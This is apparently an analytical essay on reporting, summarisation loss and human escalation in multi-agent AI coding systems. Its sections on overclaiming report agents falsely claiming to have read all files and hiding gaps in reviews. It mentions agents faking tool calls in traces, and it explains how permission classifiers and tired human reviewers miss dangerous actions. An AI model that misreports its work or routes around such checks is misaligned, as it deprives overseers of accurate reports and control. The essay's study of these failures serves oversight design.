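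Much of the format would suit agents. If severity comes first, a busy engineer knows which report to open. An action list shows the reader what they have to do. Contingency plans are especially useful when the writer won't be there to answer questions, as with a sub-agent that shuts down after its final message.

Agents should also be easier to hold to the format. Staff compliance is the most obvious weakness of I-PASS, according to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, which cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. A program that runs agents can reject a report with an empty field, although it can't easily tell whether the agent filled in a field truthfully.

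The receiver's synthesis, in which the receiver repeats the main points back, is harder to carry over to agents. A doctor who does this is about to look after the patient, and so has good reason to get the points right. An orchestrator can repeat a warning perfectly and still leave it out of its next summary. A human could repeat the points instead, but not for every agent, because 24 handovers at two and a half minutes each would take an hour. It makes more sense to keep this step for the few reports that require a person to act.

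### One password, four reports

Suppose the sub-agent in the shop ran its failing test four times before it opened the settings file and found the live password. It never used the password directly, but the test reads its settings from that file, so each run may have connected to the customer database. The sub-agent can't check, because only people can read the database's access log.

It writes first to a fellow sub-agent that is working on a similar test:

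> The login tests are set up for the live customer database, not the practice one. Don't run them until the orchestrator says it is safe. If you have run them today, tell the orchestrator when.

If this message didn't mention that the database is live, the other agent might mistake the problem for an ordinary broken setting and rerun the tests to find the fault. Each run could change customer records. The message leaves out the password and its location because the other agent needs neither.

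The orchestrator needs to know why the work has stopped:

> I stopped before finishing the task. The login test still fails. Its settings file contains a password for the live customer database. I have not used the password. No agent should open that file or run the login tests, so any task that depends on them has to wait. I have alerted the engineer.

Without the reason, the orchestrator would see only a failed repair. It might well give the same job to another sub-agent, which would open the same file.

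The alert to the engineer is longer, because the engineer has the most to do:

> This is urgent because agents can read a password for the live customer database. It is in the settings file for the login tests, and also in my transcript, because I opened the file at 10:42. I have not used the password, but I ran the login test four times between 10:20 and 10:40, and those runs may have connected to the database. I can't check this, and I don't know whether other agents have opened the file. Could you please change the password, block the login tests and check the database's access log? The evidence is in steps 31 to 38 of my transcript.

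The four test runs are the easiest part to leave out, because the sub-agent was only doing its job when it ran them. An engineer who didn't know about them could change the password and close the case without checking whether the tests had altered customer records. If the alert didn't mention the transcript, the engineer might delete the password from the settings file and think that was enough.

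The engineer then writes to the head of technology, who is accountable for the deployment:

> This morning our coding agents could read a password for the live customer database. I changed the password at 10:55. Four test runs may have reached customer records. The database team is checking, and I expect an answer by 3 p.m. If the tests did reach the records, we may have to inform customers. Until we know, I'd like to stop the agents from working on anything involving customer accounts. Do you approve?

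The head of technology doesn't need the step numbers in the transcript. But if the engineer left out the possible access to customer records, the problem would look solved. The head of technology might let the agents carry on, and nobody would prepare to inform the customers.

A checking agent needs the trace, with the password blacked out, so that it doesn't have to rely on any of these four reports to find out whether the sub-agent ever used the password.

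## What is lost when reports are summarised and passed upward?

The sub-agent in the shop could alert the engineer directly. Without a direct channel, its warning reaches a human only if every agent above it repeats the warning, and each of those agents has to condense several reports into one.

A warning can disappear as reports are passed upward because the summary has no room for it, an agent wrongly decides it doesn't matter, or an agent makes the work look more successful than it was. Longer summaries can help with the lack of room, but they don't stop an agent from claiming to have done work it skipped.

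### Too little room, or the wrong choice

Some tasks require such a short report that an agent must omit most of the detail, even if it reads every word of the source material. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents for a one-page brief on 240 mathematical proofs. The proofs and accompanying notes came to about 380,000 tokens. If a page holds 700 tokens, the brief is less than 0.2% as long as the source material. An orchestrator that then condenses eight such pages into one has to cut seven-eighths of the remaining text.

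Agents also leave out information that their reports had room for. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files they gave the agents. When an agent had every line it needed to spot a defect, its report to the user still left the defect out 17% of the time.

In some cases the agent seems to have corrected the defect without noticing it. When the researchers asked a model to sign off a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step correctly and didn't mention the change. Smyth and colleagues suspect that the model recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it from memory instead of checking the one in the file, although they haven't established this. An orchestrator could do the same with the shop's password. It might read that a test's settings point to the live database, and report an ordinary settings error because such reports usually describe one.

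### Summaries of summaries

*Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) compares condensing agents' findings to mapmaking, where every map leaves something out and the mapmaker has to choose which distortions to accept. The person relying on an agent's summary often can't make that choice. Wu and Gartner judged from public documentation in March 2026 that Claude Code offered users no explicit control over how detailed a sub-agent's summary should be. A user can ask for more detail in words, but the agents may not follow the request.

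OpenViking, a system that stores information for agents, keeps each item as a summary of about 100 tokens, a longer version of about 1,000 tokens and the full text. Someone who doubts the short version can open a longer one.

If the system archives the original text before summarising it, somebody can go back and find what the summary dropped. If the summary replaces the text, the next summary can only draw on the previous one. Wu and Gartner predict that losses would then build up with each round, but would stay within bounds if the system kept the originals. They propose a test of this prediction but don't report running one.

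They also argue that simplifying a text twice removes little more than simplifying it once, because most of the repetition goes the first time. That may be true of a single document, but an orchestrator that merges eight reports has to cut more at every level, and merging also removes the differences between reports. Suppose seven sub-agents each find a test that fails because of a misspelt setting, and an eighth finds one that fails because it is set to connect to the live customer database. The orchestrator could truthfully write that eight tests failed because of their settings, and the engineer would see nothing urgent.

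Repeated paraphrase can also change the meaning. "Live database" might become "configured database" in one summary and "test database" in the next. Bisconti and colleagues describe "semantic drift", in which agents gradually come to use the same term for different things without a human reader noticing.

Agents also leave out information that other agents need. In Sun and colleagues' test, for example, models failed to give reviewers the project background. Wu and Gartner cite work by Cemri and colleagues that treats this as a separate kind of failure, in which an agent doesn't take account of what another agent knows or needs. This can happen even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

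### What human organisations lose

Economists were studying losses between levels long before there were AI agents. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, supposed that only a fraction a of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims, because instructions and information get distorted between them. In a firm with n levels, counting the person at the top, the share of the work at the bottom that serves that person's aims is

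aⁿ⁻¹

If a is 0.9 and the firm has four levels, the share is 0.9³, or 73%. If each manager has eight subordinates, an extra level multiplies the workforce at the bottom by 8 but the useful work by only 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. Each unit of useful work therefore costs about 11% more in workers' wages, before the firm pays the extra managers. At some point another level costs more than it brings in, which is why, according to Williamson, firms stop growing.

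The model treats the loss at each level as fixed. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) simulate organisations in which the quality of communication changes over time. They conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover, even in a stable environment and without a hierarchy. A simulation can make the conjecture plausible but can't prove it. Recovery is also easier for agents than for companies, because a human can stop them and start again with fresh copies and the original instructions. If the conjecture applies to agents at all, it probably applies most to groups that run for weeks and keep their memory.

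These models don't show which information is lost. In three laboratory experiments, O'Reilly and Roberts (1974, *Information Filtration in Organizations*) found that people passed favourable information upward more readily than unfavourable information, and withheld more when they didn't trust their superior.

But people also distort information when they have no boss to please. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974), in *Transmission of Attitude-Relevant Information Through a Communication Chain*, asked female college students to summarise a speech about legalising marijuana for a discussion partner. Some partners seemed to favour legalisation, and others seemed to oppose it. Judges who read only the summaries thought those written for supporters came from a more favourable speech. The bias was clearer when more time passed between the speech and the summary.

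### Agents that claim work they did not do

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents' reports match their traces. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, each of which ended in a one-page brief:

- a security audit of a billing service, with 100 files
- a review of the computing infrastructure behind another system, with 100 files
- a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release, with 221 files
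- the check of 240 mathematical proofs
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks of work, based on 519 documents

The prompts were neutral and asked each agent to explain the scope of its review. Each of the eight commercial models could take in all the files for a job at once. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

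The researchers used software to check which files each agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent or any of its sub-agents had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one required file unopened in 67.9% of runs.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each incomplete review with the list of untouched files. It sorted the reviews into those that disclosed the gap, those that didn't mention it, and those that falsely claimed to be complete. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together, these groups made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews overall, ranging from 59% to 96% depending on the model.

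| Model | Runs with an unread file | Of these, falsely claimed to be complete | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
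| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never opened 85 of them. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 honestly reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and called a group of 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

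The false claims often hid real problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers at least knew the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues also ran a separate experiment on delegation. They required the three Claude and three GPT-5.6 models to use sub-agents in one condition and forbade it in the other, with 600 runs in each. With sub-agents, the agents reported 70% of the planted defects, up from 50%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But 94% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, up from 81%. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183, while reviews that admitted a gap fell from 66 to 12.

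The orchestrators may not have known about the gaps, because they depended on what the sub-agents told them. The gaps were also smaller when agents had to delegate. Those agents touched 97% of the files on average, compared with 87% when agents couldn't delegate, and an agent that has missed three files out of 500 may not realise it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the judge saw only the final reports and the list of files. According to Smyth and colleagues, however, Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims to users without verifying them.

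These rates probably don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large collections of files with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. But overclaiming also happens in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 real coding sessions, in which agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 23% of the episodes where an agent acted against the developer's wishes.

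### Why would an agent exaggerate?

Employees may hide bad news because they fear blame or hope for promotion. A sub-agent that stops running after its final message has no career to protect, and nothing in these jobs gave it a reason to distrust the reader, but training could still lead it to write reports that hide bad news.

If the people or models that grade an agent's work see only its final report, they may score a confident account of a complete review above an honest account of a partial one. Training would then penalise agents for admitting that a review was incomplete. OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for its o3 model's false claims about its own actions. To correct this, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In the study, 94% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading.

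Overclaiming could also arise without any reward for false reports. If the tasks in training were easy enough that the model always finished them, claiming to finish and actually finishing would have earned the same score. The difference would appear only when the model was given a long, tedious job. Smyth and colleagues offer both explanations but didn't test either.

Bisconti and colleagues describe how training on people's preferences can also teach models to reflect what their readers believe and approve of. Their summaries might resemble those written by Manis and colleagues' students, with the facts slanted towards what the reader seems to want.

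Training a whole team on a shared reward, as Zarov and colleagues did, makes the problem harder to correct, because it gets harder to tell which messages helped as runs get longer. Only 2 of the 84 papers and systems in Zhang's collection give a training signal for individual messages, and only one of these estimates how much difference a message made. In Zhang's breakdown, the reward Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 has terms for performance, parallel work and finishing, but no separate term for accurate reporting. A sub-agent that delays the team with an awkward warning might get no reward for it, or even lower everyone's reward.

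### How much does a second route help?

Suppose a warning has to pass through three agents, and each one keeps it with probability 0.9. The chance that it reaches the human is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or 73%. With four agents, the number that may write up a fact from the bottom layer in Claude Code, it falls to 66%. With seven, it is below half. The 0.9 is only an assumption. If each agent instead kept 83% of warnings, the rate at which Smyth and colleagues' agents reported defects they had fully read, 58% would get through three agents. Reviewing files and relaying warnings are different tasks, however, so this only illustrates how quickly the losses add up.

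Now add a second route that catches half of the warnings that the chain loses. The chance that a warning arrives becomes

0.729 + 0.5 × 0.271 = 0.8645

or 86%. Halving the loss at each agent, so that each keeps 95%, would have almost the same effect. So would removing two of the three agents, which would give 90%.

The calculation assumes that the second route is just as likely to catch a warning that the chain lost as any other warning. It may not be. Suppose a fraction s of the warnings that the chain loses are ones that the second route would always miss too, and that it still catches half of the rest. The chance of arrival is then

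0.729 + 0.5 × (1 − s) × 0.271

| Share of lost warnings that both routes always miss | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Half | 80% |
| Four-fifths | 76% |
| All | 73% |

If the supervisor and the worker are the same model, and so share the same biases, s could be high.

Shared blind spots also affect which warnings get through the chain. If all three agents are copies that make exactly the same choices, the other two will pass on any warning that the first one keeps. In that extreme case, 90% of warnings arrive instead of 73%, but the missing 10% are always the same sort of warning, and another copy of the model would not catch them.

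### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is probably to have software compare the report with the trace. Smyth and colleagues used no model judgement to work out which files an agent had opened, and a company could do the same whenever an agent claims to have read everything. A log of opened files would have immediately shown that the claim about the 240 proofs was false. The company would have to keep the log and have agents state their claims in a form that software can check against it.

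This works for claims about actions, such as which files an agent read or which tests it ran. It can't show that the code is secure. An agent can also open a file without reading it properly. Among the runs that touched every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. The trace is also only trustworthy if agents can't edit it. In July's attack on Hugging Face, some agents faked tool calls in their traces.

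Humans can also read a few raw traces chosen at random. Economic theory gives this some support. Calvo and a co-author showed that loss of control between levels need not limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, although it may if they can. The argument assumes that employees behave well because they might be caught. Agents may not respond to that possibility, so the main benefit of random reading is probably that humans find out what is happening.

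Reading a few randomly chosen traces is a good way to find common behaviour, but it can easily miss rare events. About 36% of runs in the main experiment falsely claimed a complete review. If a company's agents did this equally often, someone who checked five random traces would have an 89% chance of finding at least one case. To have a 95% chance of finding something that happens in one run out of a hundred, they would need to read about 300 traces. If only one of the shop's 24 agents has seen the password, an engineer who reads three of the agents' traces at random has a one in eight chance of opening the right one.

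Reading the files also takes a long time. At 5 tokens a second, a person would need about an hour for the security audit and about 21 hours for the proof review. A reader could compare the agent's description of its work with the list of files it opened in minutes, and would catch many of the false claims agents made in the study.

A checker built on a different model takes less human time, but it has to read the evidence again. If it repeats the whole review, the reading roughly doubles. If it checks only the problems listed in the report, it saves most of that effort but can't find any that the report left out.

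A different model may also have some of the same weaknesses. All 12 models in the study, from seven developers, misled their readers in more than half of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't show that they would overlook the same things when checking someone else's report, but a company shouldn't assume that a model from another developer will be an independent checker. Bisconti and colleagues warn that several checkers can also fail together if they defer to one another's judgements. Each checker should therefore give its verdict before seeing any others.

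Agreement between copies of one model is especially weak evidence that a verdict is right. Smyth and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 judge each incomplete review eight more times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but a biased judge could also give consistent verdicts. The software had already shown the judge which files the agent hadn't opened, an advantage most checkers lack.

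A bypass channel avoids the losses between the sub-agent and the engineer, but it takes up the engineer's attention. If 24 agents each send one unnecessary alert a day and each alert takes five minutes to check, the engineer loses two hours a day.

The delegation experiment gives only indirect support for such a channel. Agents admitted to incomplete work much less often when they had to use sub-agents, but a direct message from the sub-agents could have helped only if they had noticed the gaps and the orchestrators had left them out.

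The shop would have the same problem, because a sub-agent that doesn't think the password is worth mentioning will neither report it nor send an alert about it. A hook script that searches for passwords doesn't rely on that judgement, but it finds only what somebody programmed it to look for. If the test had reached customer records without a password, the script would have found nothing, and the engineer would have had to rely on an agent noticing that something was wrong.

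## When should an agent call for a human, and what if nobody answers in time?

An agent that notices a problem still has to decide whether to interrupt the engineer. If all 24 agents in the shop ask about everything, the engineer will do nothing but answer them. If they hardly ever ask, the engineer may first hear about a mistake from a customer.

### When is an interruption worth it?

Suppose an action has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action does harm H. An agent that acts alone then causes an average loss of p × H. If it asks first, the company pays a cost C, which covers the engineer's time and the delay to the work. As long as the engineer would catch any mistake, the agent should escalate when

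p × H > C

Say C is £10. One agent is about to reword a button. The new wording has a 20% chance of being wrong, but fixing it would cost £5, so the expected loss is £1 and the agent should go ahead. Another agent is about to delete 3,000 customer accounts that it has judged to be duplicates. It is 99% sure, but a mistake would cost £50,000, so the expected loss is £500 and it should ask.

A rule based on confidence alone would get both cases wrong. If agents asked a human whenever they were less than 90% sure, the first agent would interrupt the engineer about a button and the second would delete the accounts. With £50,000 at stake, acting alone would make sense only if the agent were more than 99.98% sure, and agents probably can't reliably tell 99.98% from 99%. The size of the possible harm is usually easier to judge than the chance of error.

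Human reviewers miss mistakes too. If the engineer catches a fraction d of them, asking is worthwhile when d × p × H > C. An engineer who catches half of the mistakes saves the company an average of £250 on the deletion, compared with £500 for one who catches them all.

A backup can also change whether the agent should ask, but only if somebody is likely to notice a mistake in time to use it. Suppose the company can then restore the accounts for £200. If somebody notices in time 95% of the time, a wrong deletion costs an average of 0.95 × £200 + 0.05 × £50,000 = £2,690. With a 1% chance of error, the expected loss is about £27, so the agent should still ask. If somebody would notice 99.9% of the time, the expected loss falls to £2.50 and the agent can go ahead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should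 show whether the user could recover from an action.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose an agent changes 200 prices, each with a 0.1% chance of an error that costs £5,000. The expected loss per change is £5, so no single change justifies a £10 interruption. But the expected loss from all 200 is £1,000, and there is an 18% chance of at least one error. If the engineer can check the whole list for £50 before the prices go live, the agent should ask once about the list. Software can keep a running total of the risk to catch cases like this, which an agent would miss if it assessed each change separately.

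Steps that are harmless separately can be harmful together. An agent may have permission to export customer addresses and to upload files to a supplier, but not to send the supplier the addresses. A reviewer who sees only the upload request has no reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing reviewers the earlier steps accounted for most of the fall in unsafe approvals. When the software also told them what the combined steps would do, unsafe approvals fell further and decisions were faster, although with wide uncertainty. These reviewers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests than those shown only the earlier steps. A confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, so the paper recommends linking every claim in it to evidence.

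### Acting alone, notifying and asking permission

Nobody can estimate p and H for every command, so designers usually sort actions into tiers in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement based on whether someone can undo an action and how much damage it could do. The software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a human.

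It is also useful to have a tier in which the agent acts and then tells a human. This works when the human can still reverse the action after reading the message. In the shop, the tiers might look like this:

| Action | If it is a mistake | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in the project | The engineer restores the earlier version | Acts alone |
| Reset the practice database that other agents use | Other agents lose some work | Acts and notifies the engineer |
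| Change records in the live customer database | Customers may lose orders | Asks first |
| Publish customer data | Nobody can get it back | Never does it |

Companies differ in which actions they require a human to approve. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Claude Code. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had built a hook that sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and sent sensitive actions to a human over Slack. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let the software approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto checks every command by hand when the agent can affect live infrastructure. Vorwerck wrote the article for the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, so the examples come from satisfied customers.

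The Nuro engineer stopped using his hook when Anthropic released auto mode, in which a classifier, itself a language model, replaces most permission prompts. Auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that agents can read files and edit those in the project without a check. The classifier reviews almost everything else, including shell commands and requests to start sub-agents. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

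Sub-agents need an extra check because a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user. A task the user never wanted would therefore look authorised. The classifier checks the task before the orchestrator hands it over, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when it returns. If the second check finds a problem, the software adds a warning to the results for the orchestrator but does not send the warning to the user.

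If the sub-agent in the shop tried to use the password, the classifier would probably block it, because Anthropic designed it to stop things like unauthorised use of credentials. But the refusal goes back to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the job, so the engineer might never hear about the password.

### How Tiered Agentic Oversight decides

An AI system can have several levels of its own before a case reaches a human. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed test of this idea. Its system is modelled on the way a nurse refers a case to a doctor and a doctor to a specialist.

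One agent reads the case and lists the expertise it needs, such as a pharmacist or a heart specialist. Another assigns each of these roles to a tier:

1. Up to three agents screen the case for obvious risks.
2. Up to two specialists examine it more closely.
3. One expert resolves the most difficult or critical cases.

Every agent gives a risk level (low, medium, high or critical), its confidence from 0 to 1 and its reasons, and says whether to escalate. A tier escalates the case if any one of its agents says to, or if the tier jointly decides to. The next tier can refuse the case and return it with comments. Higher tiers accepted 85% of the escalations from the first tier and 70% of those from the second. A last agent reads all the opinions, including those from tiers whose escalation failed, and writes the final assessment.

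The team is fixed at the start, so if the second agent assigned nobody to a higher tier, there is nobody to escalate to. The published algorithm also has no step that waits for a human, so it doesn't specify what the system should do if a doctor doesn't reply.

Kim and colleagues compared the system with ten other methods on five medical safety tests. These were the results with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

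| Test | Tiered system | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Unethical medical requests (score out of 5) | 4.85 | 4.81 |
| Appropriate answers to risky medical questions | 64.6% | 60.6% |
| Multiple-choice questions on health and safety | 92.0% | 91.3% |
| Triage decisions that follow a given ethical principle | 62.0% | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests with images, share resisted | 90.3% | 89.2% |

The leads are small, and on every test the system's error range overlaps with at least one runner-up's. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the lead on risky medical questions grew to 8.2 points. The first row is hard to interpret because the paper says the score measures harmfulness, with lower being safer, but treats higher scores as better. If the description is right, the tiered system came last of the 11 methods on that test.

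The same problem affects one of the paper's main design lessons. On that test, the score fell most when the researchers removed the first tier, and they conclude that this tier matters most for safety. In a separate comparison, giving the strongest models to the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere. This makes sense whichever way the scale runs, because an agent in the lowest tier that misses a danger may prevent anyone else from looking at the case. The researchers also added agents instructed to play down risks and avoid escalating. Safety declined as they added more of these agents, but less than in two rival systems.

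Six doctors then worked through 20 triage cases. They decided each case themselves before seeing the agents' assessments and the system's recommendation. The system got 8 of the 20 right (40%) by itself and 12 (60%) with the doctors' feedback, while the doctors averaged 51.8% on their own. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and spoiled none, but if each change had been equally likely to help or harm, all four would still have helped one time in 16.

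The doctors agreed moderately well on whether each case needed a human (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). They hardly agreed on whether the recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on how confident they were that the system had dealt with the main risks (−0.10). So a company that escalates a case to one expert might get a different answer than it would from another expert.

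The last agent to handle a case was typically more confident when the system asked for a human than when it didn't. The system had rated most of the cases with confidence above about 0.9 as high or critical risk. This is what the p × H rule predicts if the system is responding to the size of the harm, though Kim and colleagues call it counterintuitive. The score measures confidence in the risk assessment, so an agent that is 95% sure a patient is in danger has good reason to call a doctor. The finding is a good argument against escalating only when agents are unsure, but it doesn't show that the system was right to ask for a human in these cases.

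The agents were general-purpose models instructed to play medical roles, so they may share blind spots. Kim and colleagues haven't tested the system in a working hospital, where doctors have other patients and may tire of alerts.

### How long does the engineer take to answer?

A request that reaches the right person may still have to wait behind others. Suppose the engineer can handle 12 requests an hour, or one every five minutes on average. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly, the average time from request to answer is

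1/(requests handled per hour − requests arriving per hour)

At 6 arrivals an hour, this gives 1/(12 − 6) of an hour, or 10 minutes. The same model gives the chance that an agent is still waiting after half an hour:

| Requests per hour | Engineer's time taken up | Average time to an answer | No answer after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 37% |
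| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 78% |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 11.5 adds only 15% to the work but quadruples the wait. At 12 an hour, the queue keeps growing. The shop's 24 agents would reach that point if each asked one question every two hours. So an engineer who looks only slightly too busy may already be unable to help in an emergency.

Urgent requests get answered much sooner if they go to the front of the queue. If one of the 11.5 requests each hour is urgent and goes first, it gets an answer in about 10 minutes on average, and the others wait about 2 hours and 10 minutes. But somebody or something has to recognise which request is urgent. If agents learn that urgent requests get quick answers and start marking everything urgent, the advantage disappears.

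### When most alarms are false

The queue also fills up with false alarms. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 1% are bad. A checker that flags 90% of the bad actions and 5% of the good ones would raise 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

If the agents take 100 actions an hour, the engineer receives about 6 flags an hour, and the average wait for an answer is 10 minutes. At 200 actions an hour, the engineer receives 11.7 flags an hour and the average wait rises to 3 hours and 20 minutes, mostly because of flags on actions that were fine.

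Auto mode deals with this by checking actions twice. In Anthropic's tests, a quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones, where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. A slower second check, which looks only at actions the first one flagged, cut the wrong flags to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If 100 of 10,000 actions were overeager, the first check alone would produce about 935 flags, of which 10% would be correct. The two checks together would produce about 123 flags, of which 68% would be correct, but would miss about 10 more overeager actions.

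The miss rates are uncertain because they come from only 52 real examples. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't given permission to overwrite the project's history.

### Do people read what they approve?

The escalation rule assumes that a human who receives a request will look at it, but people who use agents for hours often don't. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command.

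The company tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. They did coding work in a test environment, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Some of that drop may come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly also get through more prompts.

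The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. At least in this setting, adding review by a tired human to a good classifier made almost no difference.

The escalation rule must also account for how many mistakes the engineer catches. If the engineer catches 13.6% of them, asking about an action with an expected loss of £50 saves an average of £6.80, which is less than the £10 it costs to ask. Careless review can therefore be worse than none, and it also gives everyone the impression that somebody has checked.

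Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify a change it wanted to make. The testers also weren't risking their own code. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval prompts don't keep people safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of the company's wider security claims.

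Reviewers in one independent experiment were more alert, though still not very alert. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to three permission systems. When a prompt showed an action that went too far, people approved it 40% of the time in a system that relied on human approval and 46% of the time in an automatic one. People who had written their own rules in advance approved 67% of these actions, but their rules had already determined which actions they saw, so the figures don't show that writing rules made them careless. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than human approval did.

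Prompts often don't tell people what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action went through under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves anything hidden in the script. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that people may keep approving because they are tired or have a deadline, so software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as a sign of trust.

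Experienced users partly replace approving an agent's actions with interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions behind them. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Someone with one session open can watch for moments when an interruption would help, but an engineer responsible for 24 agents can't watch them all and will miss most of those moments.

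### What do agents ask about?

Agents can also stop on their own. In the same measurements, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than humans interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

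A model sorted 500,000 of these stops by reason. The most common were:

- to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%)
- to clarify a vague request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

All of these help the agent get on with its task, and none of the common reasons is to warn the user about something the agent has found. The sub-agent in the shop has no need to stop, because the password doesn't prevent it from finishing. Designers who want warnings will probably have to give the agent a list of findings that it must report even if it can carry on.

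Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, are also rare. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. This is a model's estimate based on each action separately, so it can miss harm that builds up over many steps. If it is roughly right, a company could send every irreversible action to a human and still let agents take more than 99% of their actions alone. Even so, agents that took 1,500 actions an hour would send 12 requests an hour, which is more than the engineer can keep up with.

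### What should the agent do while it waits?

If nobody answers in time, the agent can stop. This is the right choice when the next step is irreversible and waiting makes nothing worse. But other agents may depend on its work, and a problem already under way continues while the agent waits. If agents usually stop, people who are tired of finding them idle in the morning may turn off the prompts that ask for human input.

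While an agent waits for an engineer's answer, it can carry on with work that somebody could undo. Suppose it has three hours of such work, and a 30% chance that the answer will make the work useless. On average it would waste 54 minutes by continuing, but lose all three hours by stopping. However, the work can become hard or impossible to undo if other agents build on it or one of them publishes it before the engineer answers. The engineer may then approve it just to avoid the trouble of undoing it.

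If nobody answers in time, the agent can take a safe default, an action someone chose in advance. Doing nothing isn't always safe. If the shop's customer password is exposed, doing nothing leaves it exposed, while blocking the login tests does little harm and is easy to reverse. But false alarms also trigger automatic defaults. If only 15% of flags are real, 85% of the automatic blocks will stop legitimate work, and anyone who can trigger flags deliberately can halt the whole system.

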